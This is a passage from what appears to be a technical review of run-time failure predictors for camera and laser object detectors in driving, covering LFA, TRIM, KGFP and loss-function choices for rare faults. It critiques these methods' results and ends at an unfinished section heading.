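Keser and Knoll present the attention weights as a way to see which stages best indicate a failure. They report these weights for Faster R-CNN. On KITTI, the second stage has the highest weight, 0.50, and the third and fourth account for most of the rest. On BDD100K, the third stage has the highest weight, 0.67. The first stage's weight is close to zero on both datasets. Keser and Knoll suggest that the deeper stages are more useful on BDD100K because its weather and lighting vary more, which makes low-level patterns less reliable.

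This is plausible, but two datasets aren't enough to establish it. They also differ in the detector's training, the number of images and the share of fault cases. A second training run on the same dataset might also give a different peak.

Researchers in language processing have argued about whether attention weights explain a network's output. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) requires an explanation to make sense to people and to represent the true reasons for the decision. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) recounts experiments in which the network often classified just as well after researchers shuffled or replaced the learned weights. But the evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that, in one broad set of tests, attention agreed with other measures of importance in tasks that compare two texts but was not a faithful explanation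 in tasks with a single text.

There are also reasons specific to *LFA* for caution in treating its learned weights as a measure of each stage's importance. Each stage of the backbone computes its map from the previous one, so information from the first stage may reach the predictor through the second, and a low weight on the first doesn't mean that its information is useless. The weights also don't reflect how large each stage's contribution is before weighting, or what the feed-forward network does with the mixture afterwards. Giving all four stages equal weight lowered AUROC by only 0.022, so the predictor doesn't depend heavily on the learned weights.

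Even a perfectly faithful weight would describe the failure predictor, not explain the detector's mistake. Suppose the second stage has a weight of 0.50 on a frame with a missed cyclist. The predictor may be responding to a faint trace of the cyclist or to the texture of dense traffic, where misses are common. Either way, the weight does not show whether the detector missed the cyclist because of low contrast, a bad proposal or non-maximum suppression. Retraining the predictor with one stage left out at a time would at least measure how much each stage matters for prediction.

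### Earlier layers in laser-based detectors

In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on laser-scan detectors by training a separate failure predictor on each layer. They used PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes. Both detectors convert the scan into a grid seen from above, which a backbone then processes much like an image. A frame counted as a fault if any real object had no predicted box with an IoU above 0.7.

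The predictor was a ResNet-18 that received the converted scan, a map from the middle of the backbone, the last map, or all three joined together. These are the AUROCs, with the processing time on an ordinary processor for the KITTI setup:

| Input | KITTI, PointPillars | nuScenes, CenterPoint | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted scan | 0.842 | 0.920 | 54 ms |
| Middle map | 0.837 | 0.933 | 9 ms |
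| Last map | 0.804 | 0.892 | 5 ms |
| All three joined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 5 ms |

The last map performed worst of the four on both datasets. On nuScenes, at the thresholds used, it missed 14% of faults and flagged 29% of fault-free frames, while the middle map missed 9% and flagged 21%. The middle map seems the best compromise overall, since it scored within 0.005 of the converted scan on KITTI and took about a sixth of the processing time.

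Combining the layers was not the best choice on either dataset. To combine them, Yatbaz and colleagues had to shrink the two earlier inputs to the size of the last map, and they note that this loses information. Shrinking the inputs did keep the combined version as fast as the last map alone.

They had expected early layers to do well because laser data is sparse. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser points, and far fewer than 1% of the values in the last map were nonzero. Camera images have a value at every pixel, so the result may not carry over to them. The negligible weight of the first stage in *LFA* might seem to confirm that it doesn't.

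However, the two studies treat the maps differently. The ResNet-18 keeps the grid, while *LFA* averages over it, which removes most of what distinguishes an early map. Position clearly mattered for the laser detectors. When Yatbaz and colleagues reduced the last map to a mean, maximum and standard deviation per channel, the AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.600 on KITTI and from 0.892 to 0.732 on nuScenes. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because *TRIM* also reduces each channel to a few statistics, and Yatbaz and colleagues still found early and middle layers more useful there than a late one. Nobody has yet published the equivalent test for cameras, with one predictor per ResNet stage and the grid intact.

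### A cascade over several layers and frames

Using several layers has a precedent for camera-based detectors, although Keser and Knoll describe it as unexplored. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, combined maps from all the layers of a ResNet-50 backbone over ten consecutive frames. Their network predicts the detector's mAP over all ten frames because they found that mAP can jump between neighbouring frames after trivial changes in viewpoint.

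Their pooling is the opposite of *LFA*'s. At each cell of a map, they average over the channels, which keeps the layout of the scene but discards the type of pattern. Ten frames give ten such grids per layer, stacked as F₁ for the first layer, F₂ for the second and so on. A convolution fᵢ shrinks each stack to the size of the next, and the network joins the two:

fᵢ(Fᵢ) ⊕ Fᵢ₊₁,

where ⊕ means stacking the channels together. Repeating this carries information from the early layers forward to the last one. Fully connected layers then place the window in one of five mAP bands, each 0.2 wide, and an mAP below 0.4 counts as a failure.

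With Faster R-CNN and four combinations of driving datasets, the cascade reached AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.929. A baseline that used only the last layer, averaged over the grid, scored between 0.560 and 0.644. With RetinaNet, the cascade scored between 0.860 and 0.917, and the baseline between 0.564 and 0.746. The cascade took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 28 for the detector.

These gains are several times larger than those of *LFA*, and the extra frames don't explain them, because the baseline had the same ten frames. But the cascade differs from the baseline in three ways. It uses more layers, keeps the grid until the end, and learns from five ordered bands of mAP instead of two classes. Rahman and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the extra layers.

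Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In one combination, the cascade has a false-alarm rate of 6.4% at 95% recall. By the same rule as in the DETR calculation, its AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.936, or 0.889, but the published value is 0.873. An error of this size wouldn't close the gap to the baseline, but it makes the exact scores less trustworthy.

Predicting mAP over a window hides single misses even more than predicting it per frame, because missing a pedestrian in one frame out of ten barely changes the window's mAP.

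## Adding a general-purpose vision model, and telling failure from unfamiliarity

*LFA* and the last-map predictors learn only from the detector's own features. In Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), Zimmermann and colleagues combine the detector's features with information from a vision foundation model, a large image network pre-trained on broad data. They compare KGFP with out-of-distribution (OOD) methods, which flag unfamiliar images. Interpreting that comparison requires distinguishing unfamiliar images from failed detections.

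### Unfamiliar images and failed detections

An image may or may not resemble the detector's training data, and the detector may or may not succeed on it. This gives four combinations:

| | Detector finds every pedestrian | Detector misses a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A dry street at noon, with two people well apart | The same street with the two arm in arm, where non-maximum suppression deletes one of the boxes |
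| Unfamiliar image | A street in heavy snow, where dark coats stand out clearly | A street in thick fog, with a person at the kerb barely visible |

An OOD detector should flag both images in the bottom row, and a failure predictor should flag both in the right-hand column. Both would flag the fog and pass the two people well apart. But the OOD detector would also pass the couple arm in arm, where the object detector missed someone, and flag the snow, where the object detector didn't fail.

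*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the failure predictor's task "out-of-model-scope" detection. A network's scope is the set of inputs on which its output is correct. This scope changes with the network, whereas familiarity depends only on the training data.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much detecting errors differs from detecting unfamiliar images for image classifiers. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector from the known labels and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images contained classes the classifier had never learned, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse when the unfamiliar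 images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered copies of familiar ones, and it also rejected many of these images that the classifier had got right. The ranking of six real monitoring methods also changed when they were graded on detecting errors instead of unfamiliarity.

A classifier is always wrong about an image whose class isn't among its labels, so rejecting such images never discards a correct prediction. But an object detector that has never seen a kangaroo can still find every pedestrian in a street with a kangaroo in it, so a new kind of object is probably a weaker sign of failure for a detector than for a classifier.

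Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but there was no obvious step at which the images became unfamiliar. Failure is easier to define, because the classifier is either right or wrong about an image. Whether a detector missed a pedestrian is also definite, given a rule for matching detections to labelled objects.

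Still, unfamiliar images are harder on average. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) trained a normalizing flow on foundation-model features of Cityscapes street images to rank Indian street images by familiarity. They then tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The one with a ResNet-50 backbone had a mean IoU of 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. That is a modest gain for discarding three-quarters of the images, and segmentation scores are weak evidence about single missed objects.

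### Three measures of unfamiliarity

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted three OOD methods, designed for classifiers, to YOLOv8's feature maps. They fitted the methods only to images in which YOLOv8 had found every person, with no examples of failure, so that a departure from those images would count as a warning. Results from Guérin and colleagues give this choice some support. Leaving misclassified images out of the data for one simple monitor raised its recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

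The nearest-neighbour method comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). It rescales each image's feature vector to length 1 and scores the image by its distance to the k-th closest training image. Zimmermann and colleagues pool each feature map over its grid and use the fifth-closest image. For example, a pooled vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the fifth-closest training vector is (0.8, 0.6), the distance is √0.08, or about 0.28. Rescaling removes the overall strength of the response, so (6, 8) would get the same score, even though a weak response might itself be a sign of a murky scene.

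Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, look at which channels respond together. If F is a feature map with one row per channel and one column per cell, the Gram matrix is

G = FFᵀ.

To compute each entry of G, the method multiplies the activations of two channels cell by cell and adds up the products, so the entry is large when two patterns occur in the same places. Higher-order versions raise the activations to a power first, which emphasises the strongest ones. The method records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images, then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside those ranges. If an entry ranged from 2 to 10 in training and the new value is 12, its deviation is (12 − 10) / 10, or 0.2.

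Sastry and Oore keep separate ranges for each predicted class. A street scene has no single class, so the version for YOLOv8 has one set of ranges per map. This probably makes it much less sensitive, because one odd image among tens of thousands can widen a range.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is its residual. If the training features vary along the first two axes and hardly at all along the third, the vector (3, 2, 5) has a residual of length 5. ViM then treats the residual as the score of an imaginary extra class and compares it with the classifier's real class scores. This gives the same ranking as

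α‖r‖ − ln Σ exp(lᵢ),

where r is the residual, the lᵢ are the class scores and α is a scaling constant. A large residual and low class scores both make an image look unfamiliar.

Zimmermann and colleagues' "ViM" results on YOLOv8 come from a simplified version of the method, which keeps 100 directions per map and uses only the length of the residual. It omits the half that compares the input with known classes, and Wang and colleagues report that the full score is much better than the residual alone.

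### How KGFP works

KGFP combines YOLOv8's feature maps with an embedding from DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The embedding is a vector that summarises the whole image. KGFP keeps both networks frozen and trains only the parts that connect them.

1. YOLOv8 processes the image at 640 by 640 pixels. KGFP takes three maps from its feature pyramid, with grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and 256, 512 and 512 channels. They correspond to small, medium and large objects.
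2. KGFP converts the maps to the same number of channels and enlarges them all to 80 × 80. An attention layer, which treats each scale as one item, passes information between them, and KGFP then adds the three maps together.
3. It cuts the result into 400 patches of 4 × 4 cells. Two self-attention blocks exchange information between patches.
4. DINO processes the same image separately and outputs a vector of 768 numbers. Two cross-attention blocks bring this vector into the patches, with queries computed from the patches and keys and values computed from DINO's vector.
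5. One encoder pools the patches and reduces them to a vector of 64 numbers, e₁. A second encoder, a network with five layers, reduces DINO's 768 numbers to another vector of 64, e₂.
6. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors: s = e₁ · e₂ / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The cross-attention in step 4 gives every patch the same transformed copy of DINO's vector, regardless of what the patch contains. Attention weights come from a softmax over the keys, and because DINO supplies only one vector, there is only one key and its weight is always 1. Zimmermann and colleagues write that the detector's features can "query" DINO's knowledge, but those features don't affect what the cross-attention returns.

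For training, KGFP converts the score to a failure probability, p = (1 − s) / 2, and minimises the binary cross-entropy

L = −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p),

where z is 1 if YOLOv8 missed at least one person and 0 if it found everyone. Suppose that s is 0.9, which makes p equal to 0.05. The loss is then only 0.05 if the detector found everyone but 3.0 if it missed someone. Training therefore pulls the two vectors together on fault-free images and pushes them apart on fault cases. At run time, KGFP accepts an image if s is above 0.843, an angle of less than about 33 degrees, and rejects it otherwise.

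### Results on ordinary photographs

The main test uses 2,693 COCO photographs that contain 10,777 people. Zimmermann and colleagues measure person recall, the share of people the detector finds, among the images that each method accepts:

| Method | Features | Learned from failures? | Person recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | none | no | 64.3% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | YOLOv8 | no | 65.1% | 0.543 |
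| Gram matrices | YOLOv8 | no | 65.4% | 0.525 |
| ViM residual | YOLOv8 | no | 65.5% | 0.533 |
| ViM residual | DINO | no | 65.2% | – |
| Ordinary classifier | DINO | yes | 69.1% | – |
| KGFP with an ordinary classifier head | both | yes | 83.7% | – |
| KGFP | both | yes | 84.5% | 0.929 |

Recall rises from 64.3% to 84.5% because KGFP rejects many of the images in which the detector missed people. KGFP doesn't change the detector's boxes, so the detector doesn't find any more people.

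All the recall figures apply at a 5% false positive rate, which here means that KGFP rejects 5% of fault-free images. In OOD research, the term often means the share of unfamiliar images that a method accepts as familiar. By analogy, KGFP would accept only 5% of the fault cases, which would be an excellent safety result, but the published averages rule out this meaning. Person recall with KGFP is 84.5% at a 5% rate and averages 90.4% over all rates. Recall therefore rises with the rate, as it should if a higher rate means rejecting more images.

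Even that figure is a target rather than a measured result. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the threshold on images held out from COCO's training set, which YOLOv8 was trained on, and they don't report the threshold's false-alarm rate on the test photographs.

They also don't report the share of images that KGFP rejects, or the share of fault cases it catches at this threshold. The recall figures do allow an estimate of how many people are in the rejected images. Let r be the share of all people who appear in rejected images, and q the detector's recall on those images. Then

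0.845(1 − r) + qr = 0.643, so r = 0.202 / (0.845 − q).

r would be 0.24 if the detector found nobody in the rejected images, and 0.59 if it found half of the people in them. So the rejected images contain at least about a quarter of all the people, and probably far more. The share of images rejected may be smaller, since crowded images are more likely to contain a miss. A system that used KGFP would still need another way to handle a large part of its input.

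An AUROC of 0.929 is high for this field, but the missed-person rule may make the task easier than it looks. Like the any-missed-object rule, it is biased towards crowded images. COCO contains both portraits and crowds, so a predictor could do well by estimating the number of people. Zimmermann and colleagues tested neither a count of the detector's boxes nor a classifier trained on its confidence scores as a baseline.

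KGFP's lead over the OOD methods is weak evidence for its design. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so they contain little that is unfamiliar, and we would expect OOD methods to score near chance if the detector mostly fails on familiar images. This supports the distinction that Guérin and colleagues draw. Zimmermann and colleagues agree that the fairer comparison is with methods that learned from the same fault labels. The classifier that used only DINO's embedding learned from those labels and predicts strictly from the image. It reached 69.1%, far below the versions that also use YOLOv8's maps.

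Zimmermann and colleagues say that DINO improves failure prediction over detector features alone, but they don't report results for a predictor trained on fault labels with only YOLOv8's feature maps. Even their version without cross-attention receives DINO's embedding through the second encoder. A predictor without DINO might score 75% or 84%, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from DINO.

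### Sketches, tattoos and bad weather

To test KGFP on unfamiliar images, Zimmermann and colleagues used a benchmark from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*. It has 6,782 images, collected through web searches such as "cartoon + dog" and labelled with COCO's classes. They fall into six domains, and an ordinary Faster R-CNN's mAP drops from 37.4% on COCO to 16.4% on them. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the thresholds from COCO, as a user would have to do without labels for the new images. The table gives person recall among accepted images:

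| Domain | Accept every image | Nearest neighbours | ViM residual | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 66.1% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Average | 29.1% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

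Zimmermann and colleagues report an average person recall of 34.2% over six novel visual domains, and 71.4% on the best of them. These results contradict the claim in their conclusion that recall is 85% on novel domains as well as on ordinary data.

KGFP's average is only 1.4 points above that of nearest neighbours, and it trails both OOD methods on sketches and trails nearest neighbours on handmade objects. These comparisons are rough because a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on COCO may give a very different rate on sketches. The OOD methods may do well on sketches partly because they reject more images. On cartoons, handmade objects and tattoos, recall with the Gram-matrix method is exactly the same as with no predictor, so the method probably rejected almost no images.

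KGFP has a clearer lead in AUROC, averaging 0.803 over the six domains, against 0.689 for nearest neighbours, 0.662 for the ViM residual and 0.524 for Gram matrices. So some of what KGFP learned from failures on photographs carries over to other kinds of images. Nearest neighbours and the ViM residual also do much better than on COCO, presumably because unfamiliar images and fault cases overlap more in these domains.

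The weather images, which are real photographs of rain, snow and fog, are the most relevant to driving. YOLOv8 finds a slightly larger share of the people in them than in ordinary COCO photographs (66.1% against 64.3%), so many of them belong to the combination in which the image is unfamiliar but the detector succeeds. But KGFP is much less useful on them, raising recall by only 5.3 points, to 71.4%, compared with 20.2 points on COCO. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the 71.4% as close to KGFP's performance on ordinary data, but most of it is the detector's own performance.

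### Does disagreement between two models signal failure?

Zimmermann and colleagues explain KGFP's score as a measure of agreement between the detector's features and DINO's embedding. They argue that the two vectors should match in meaning when the detector works within its competence, and diverge when the image is outside the competence of either network. They say this divergence gives a signal that "reliably flags unsafe images".

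The mathematical part of the argument is sound. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 64 dimensions, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125, so the threshold of 0.843 is nearly seven standard deviations above zero. If the encoders produced meaningless output, KGFP would raise an alarm by default, a protection that an ordinary classifier lacks.

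However, a trained network can map an unfamiliar image to vectors close to those of familiar images rather than to random ones, and the tattoo results suggest that this happens often. YOLOv8 finds fewer than one in ten of the people in the tattoo images, so a reliable alarm would reject nearly all of those images and accept only the few on which the detector succeeded. Recall among the accepted images would then be high. With KGFP it is 11.9%, so KGFP accepts images in which the detector misses almost everyone.

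The two vectors are also not independent. Cross-attention adds DINO's embedding to the detector's branch before the comparison, and both encoders learn together from the fault labels, so training adjusts the angle between their outputs in whatever way reduces the loss. The DINO encoder could output almost the same vector for every image while the detector's branch alone learned to separate fault cases from fault-free images. KGFP's score would still be a cosine, but it would not compare two views of the scene. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the average similarity stayed below 0.9 during training, which shows that the vectors had not all become identical, but the DINO encoder's output could still have been nearly constant.

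Their experiments with parts of KGFP removed or replaced are more informative:

| Version | Person recall, COCO | Person recall, six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Full KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| No attention across scales | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| No self-attention between patches | 84.2% | 34.1% |
| No cross-attention to DINO | 83.4% | 32.5% |
| No attention of any kind | 82.3% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary classifier head instead of the cosine | 83.7% | 34.2% |

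Removing cross-attention keeps the two branches separate until the final comparison and lowers recall on COCO by only 1.1 points, so mixing DINO into the detector's branch isn't essential. But the ordinary classifier head, which doesn't measure an angle, comes within 0.8 points of the cosine version on COCO and ties with it on the six domains. If the cosine gave real protection on unfamiliar images, it should have done better than the classifier head on those domains.

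Even the 0.8 points are uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues report a recall of 84.5% for KGFP with DINO in this comparison but 85.1% in their comparison of foundation models, a difference of 0.6 points for what appears to be the same setup. The cosine looks like one workable way to build a classifier, but its success is little evidence that disagreement between models signals failure.

To test whether KGFP really compares two views of the same scene, one could replace each image's DINO embedding, after training, with that of a different, randomly chosen image. If KGFP does compare them, its predictions should become much worse. If the predictions hardly change, they depend almost entirely on the detector's maps.

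### The choice of foundation model and its cost

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three other foundation models in place of DINO: its successor, DINOv2, and two models that learned to match images with text, CLIP and SigLIP.

| Model | Parameters | Person recall, COCO | Person recall, six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 86 million | 85.1% | 34.2% |
| SigLIP | 87 million | 84.8% | 35.2% |
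| CLIP | 427 million | 84.5% | 32.6% |
| DINOv2 | 304 million | 84.4% | 33.9% |

They attribute DINO's lead on COCO to its training method, which they think preserves fine visual cues such as partial occlusion and unusual poses. But DINO leads the weakest model by only 0.7 points, about as much as the unexplained difference between the two DINO results, and SigLIP is ahead on the six domains. The choice of model seems to matter little for KGFP, perhaps because all four supply equally useful information or because none supplies much.

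The choice of foundation model matters far more for detecting unfamiliar images. Keser and colleagues tested foundation models on photographs of unexpected obstacles on the road, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. The best version of Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions, wrongly accepted 16% of the obstacle images as familiar. The best versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINO accepted 23%, 30% and 45%. Grounding DINO also detected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens as unfamiliar, but it missed about a third of the images of real rain. A foundation model that does well with artificial weather may therefore do much worse with real weather.

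The size of KGFP's final vectors and the training algorithm mattered more than the foundation model. Two versions with longer vectors reached only 65.1% and 67.1% on COCO, barely better than accepting every image. A similar predictor will probably take some effort to train properly.

Adding a foundation model also removes one of the main advantages of feature maps, that the detector already computes them. KGFP's own trainable parts have only 2.6 million parameters, but DINO has 86 million and has to process every image that KGFP checks. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge a significant overhead but give no timings. They suggest using a smaller model or checking only some of the frames. At 10 frames a second, checking every tenth frame leaves a second between checks, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Until somebody trains the same predictor without DINO, it is hard to say whether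 the extra computation is worthwhile.

There are other ways to use outside knowledge. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, *DECIDER* (2024) uses text descriptions of each class to produce a second set of predictions, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the size of a network's error from several OOD scores. The second method seems a sensible compromise because it treats unfamiliarity as one clue to failure and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give it.

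In robotics, some monitors need no failure labels. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes one that uses the internal features of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Over 600 simulated task attempts, it predicted which ones would fail with an AUROC of 0.909, close to monitors trained on failures. *ReAP* (2026) lists several others that use pre-trained vision-language models to recognise failures. But a robot's attempt at a task lasts for many frames, and signs of failure may appear gradually. A monitor checking for a missed pedestrian in a single image has no such sequence to use, and on COCO the methods given no examples of failure did little better than chance.

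## Training the failure predictor

A failure predictor learns from pairs, each consisting of the features of one image and a label that records whether the detector failed on it. Producing these pairs takes careful planning, because the detector must already be finished and the images must be new to it. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the procedure in four stages in their 2024 paper, and Keser and Knoll follow almost the same one:

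1. Take a detector pre-trained on a general collection such as COCO, train it further on images from the target setting (fine-tuning), and then freeze its weights.
2. Run the frozen detector on annotated images that played no part in its training. Save the features that the predictor will need, compare the detections with the true boxes, and label each image as a fault case or fault-free.
3. Train the predictor on these pairs.
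4. Test the predictor on further images that neither network has seen.

Both groups split KITTI's 7,481 labelled images 60/20/20, as Rahman and colleagues did in 2020. The detector gets about 4,489 images, and the predictor gets 1,496 for training and 1,496 for testing. Yatbaz and colleagues report one fault case for every ten fault-free frames on KITTI. At that ratio, the predictor has only about 136 examples of failure to learn from.

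The detector has to stay frozen after the first stage. If training the predictor changed the backbone, the detections would change too, and the fault labels would describe the old detector. This also rules out the common practice of retraining the detector on all the annotated images before deployment.

### Why the images must be new to the detector

Networks usually make fewer errors on their training images than on new ones. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) describes the extreme case, a model that makes no errors on its training data but still makes them on new data. A detector like that would produce no fault cases on its own training images, so the failure predictor would have none to learn from.

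In a milder case, suppose a detector fails on 4% of its training images and 12% of new ones. The predictor would get 60 failures from 1,500 training images, but 180 from 1,500 new images. The 60 would also be unrepresentative, because they are the failures that remained after training, such as those on tiny or almost hidden objects and objects with wrong annotations. They would include too few failures on unusual but clearly visible objects, because the detector has already learned those particular examples. The detector's feature maps may also differ between its training images and new ones, which could put the predictor's boundary between failures and successes in the wrong place.

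KGFP is an exception to this rule, because its fault labels come from photographs that YOLOv8 was trained on. Zimmermann and colleagues used the 64,115 photographs in COCO's training set that contain people. They trained the predictor on 90% of these, about 57,700, and used the other 10% to choose its alarm threshold. A held-out fifth of KITTI would have given them far fewer training examples. They probably had plenty of fault cases as well, since YOLOv8 finds only 64.3% of the people in the test photographs and is unlikely to find nearly all of those in the training photographs.

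The test photographs were new to both networks, so the AUROC of 0.929 reflects any harm from this choice. Labels from new images might have given a better predictor, but nobody has tested this. The alarm threshold is a bigger concern, because fault-free images that are new to YOLOv8 may get slightly worse scores than the ones used to set the threshold. KGFP would then reject more than the intended 5% of them. Measuring the rejection rate on the fault-free test photographs would show whether this happens, without any new training.

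*TRIM* may have the same problem. Yatbaz and colleagues used 560 nuScenes scenes to train the predictor and 140 to choose its settings. The total of 700 matches the size of nuScenes' official training set, the usual training data for a pre-trained CenterPoint. If their detector was trained on those scenes, the labels are not held out. The effect on the fault rate looks small, though, because 14.1% of the frames in the 700 scenes are fault cases, compared with 15.25% in the test scenes.

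Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by not training SSD on any KITTI images, so all of them were new to the detector. However, the predictor learned to predict the failures of a detector that nobody had adapted to street scenes.

Another option is to divide the annotated images into five parts and train five detectors, each on a different four parts. Every image then gets a label from the detector that wasn't trained on it. This could work for a predictor that uses only the image, although the labels would describe the five detectors, not the one in the vehicle. It would work badly for a predictor that uses feature maps, because the five detectors' channels would not match.

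### Neighbouring frames and a fourth set of images

Separate sets can still contain nearly identical frames. KITTI's images come from a limited number of drives, so a random split can put two views of the same parked cars into different sets. A predictor that has memorised the street will then do better in the test than on a new street. Rahman and colleagues reduced this risk on BDD100K by taking only one frame from each video. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues assigned each scene to a single set.

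A three-way split also leaves no images for choosing the predictor's settings or deciding when to stop training it. Using the test images for this makes the final score too high. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues used the 140 extra scenes for this and kept 150 others for the final test. The AUROC was 0.736 on the tuning scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes. They attribute the gap to differences between the scenes, but some of it probably arose because they chose the settings that worked best on the tuning scenes.

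### Loss functions for rare faults

Training adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Let p be the predicted probability of failure and q the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. For a fault case q = p, and for a fault-free frame q = 1 − p. The binary cross-entropy that KGFP uses then shortens to

L = −ln q.

When faults are rare, the fault-free frames dominate the average loss. With one fault per ten fault-free frames, a predictor that outputs 1/11 for every frame has an average loss of 0.30, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. But at an alarm threshold of 0.5, the predictor that outputs 1/11 would never flag a frame. There are three common ways to deal with this.

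Rahman and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and balanced sampling, drawing fault cases and fault-free frames equally often. With ten fault-free frames for every fault case, each fault case would come up ten times as often as each fault-free frame. This repetition makes the few fault cases easier to memorise, so it helps that they also used 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step.

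Keser and Knoll used class-weighted cross-entropy instead:

L = −w ln p for a fault case, and L = −ln(1 − p) for a fault-free frame,

where w is the number of fault-free frames divided by the number of fault cases. The 2024 paper by Yatbaz and colleagues gives each class the weight

W = N / (2n),

where N is the number of training frames and n is the number in that class. With 100 fault cases and 1,000 fault-free frames, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55. Their ratio is ten, so the balance between the classes is the same as in Keser and Knoll's version. If most frames are fault cases, as the published scores for DETR on KITTI imply, w is less than 1 and the weighting favours the fault-free frames.

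Focal loss also reduces the influence of frames that the predictor already gets right:

L = −α (1 − q)^γ ln q,

where α is the class weight and γ (gamma) is the focusing parameter. With γ = 0, this is ordinary weighted cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an easy frame with q = 0.9 keeps (1 − 0.9)², or 1%, of its loss, while a hard frame with q = 0.1 keeps 81%:

| Probability of the correct label, q | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Share of loss removed, γ = 2 | Share of loss removed, γ = 5 |
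|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 75% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 | 19% | 41% |

In the table, which leaves out α, the hard frame contributes 22 times as much loss as the easy one under cross-entropy and about 1,800 times as much under focal loss with γ = 2. This is useful if the many easy frames are empty, sunny roads. But a frame with a wrong label also looks hard, so focal loss makes the predictor more sensitive to annotation errors.

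Yatbaz and colleagues used focal loss with class weights in their 2023 and 2024 papers. This must be the predictor's loss, because the two classes in the formula are "error" and "no error", although the 2024 paper at one point describes it as the loss for the object detectors. In *TRIM*, they combined this loss with a class-balanced sampler.

### When 50% means average risk

Balanced sampling and class weights both change what the predictor's output means. Suppose that a group of similar frames has a true failure risk of r. Their average weighted loss is

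−w r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p),

and the value of p that minimises it is

p = w r / (w r + 1 − r).

With one fault per ten fault-free frames, the average risk is 1/11, or about 9%. If w is ten, then w r and 1 − r are both 10/11, so p is 0.5. A frame of average risk therefore gets an output of 50%. Other frames move in the same direction:

| True risk of failure | Output with a weight of ten |
|---|---|
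| 1% | 9% |
| 9% (average) | 50% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 91% |

With this weighting, an output of 91% would mean that the detector fails on about half of such frames. At a threshold of 0.5, even an ideal predictor flags every frame with above-average risk, which may be far too many. Weighting doesn't change how an ideal predictor ranks the frames, so AUROC doesn't reflect this problem.

Focal loss also shifts the outputs, even without class weights. With γ = 2, the loss for frames with a true risk of 10% is lowest when the predictor outputs about 31%. This happens because focal loss decreases only slightly when an output that is already fairly good moves closer to 0 or 1.

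The alarm threshold has to be set on held-out frames with the normal share of failures. Yatbaz and colleagues say in *TRIM* that it should depend on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. For example, if a missed failure is 20 times as bad, an alarm is worthwhile when the odds of failure are above 1 to 20, a risk of about 4.8%. Giving failures a weight of ten in training multiplies the predicted odds by ten, to 1 to 2, so the threshold on the predictor's output should be 1/3.

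With a fixed threshold of 0.5, retraining the same failure predictor can change the number of alarms considerably. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues trained their best version three times with different random starts. The ranking, measured by AUROC, hardly changed (standard deviation 0.003), but recall at 0.5 averaged 0.661 with a standard deviation of 0.104, and the false-alarm rate averaged 0.370 with a standard deviation of 0.089. Differences in missed-fault rates between papers that report a single run may often come from this variation between training runs.

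### A loss for drawing boxes around missed cars

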